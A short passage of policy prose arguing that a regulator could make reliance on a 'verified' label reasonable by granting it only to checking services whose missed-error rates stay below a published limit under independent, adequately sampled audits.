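Most clients will never study error rates, so many will keep relying on a label. A regulator could make this reliance more reasonable by reserving the word "verified" for services that keep missed errors below a published limit in independent checks. Even a patient who knew only the word would then have some evidence about performance, because a service that stopped checking properly could lose the right to use it. The regulator would need large enough samples to notice a decline in checking, and enough independence to act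 against a popular company.
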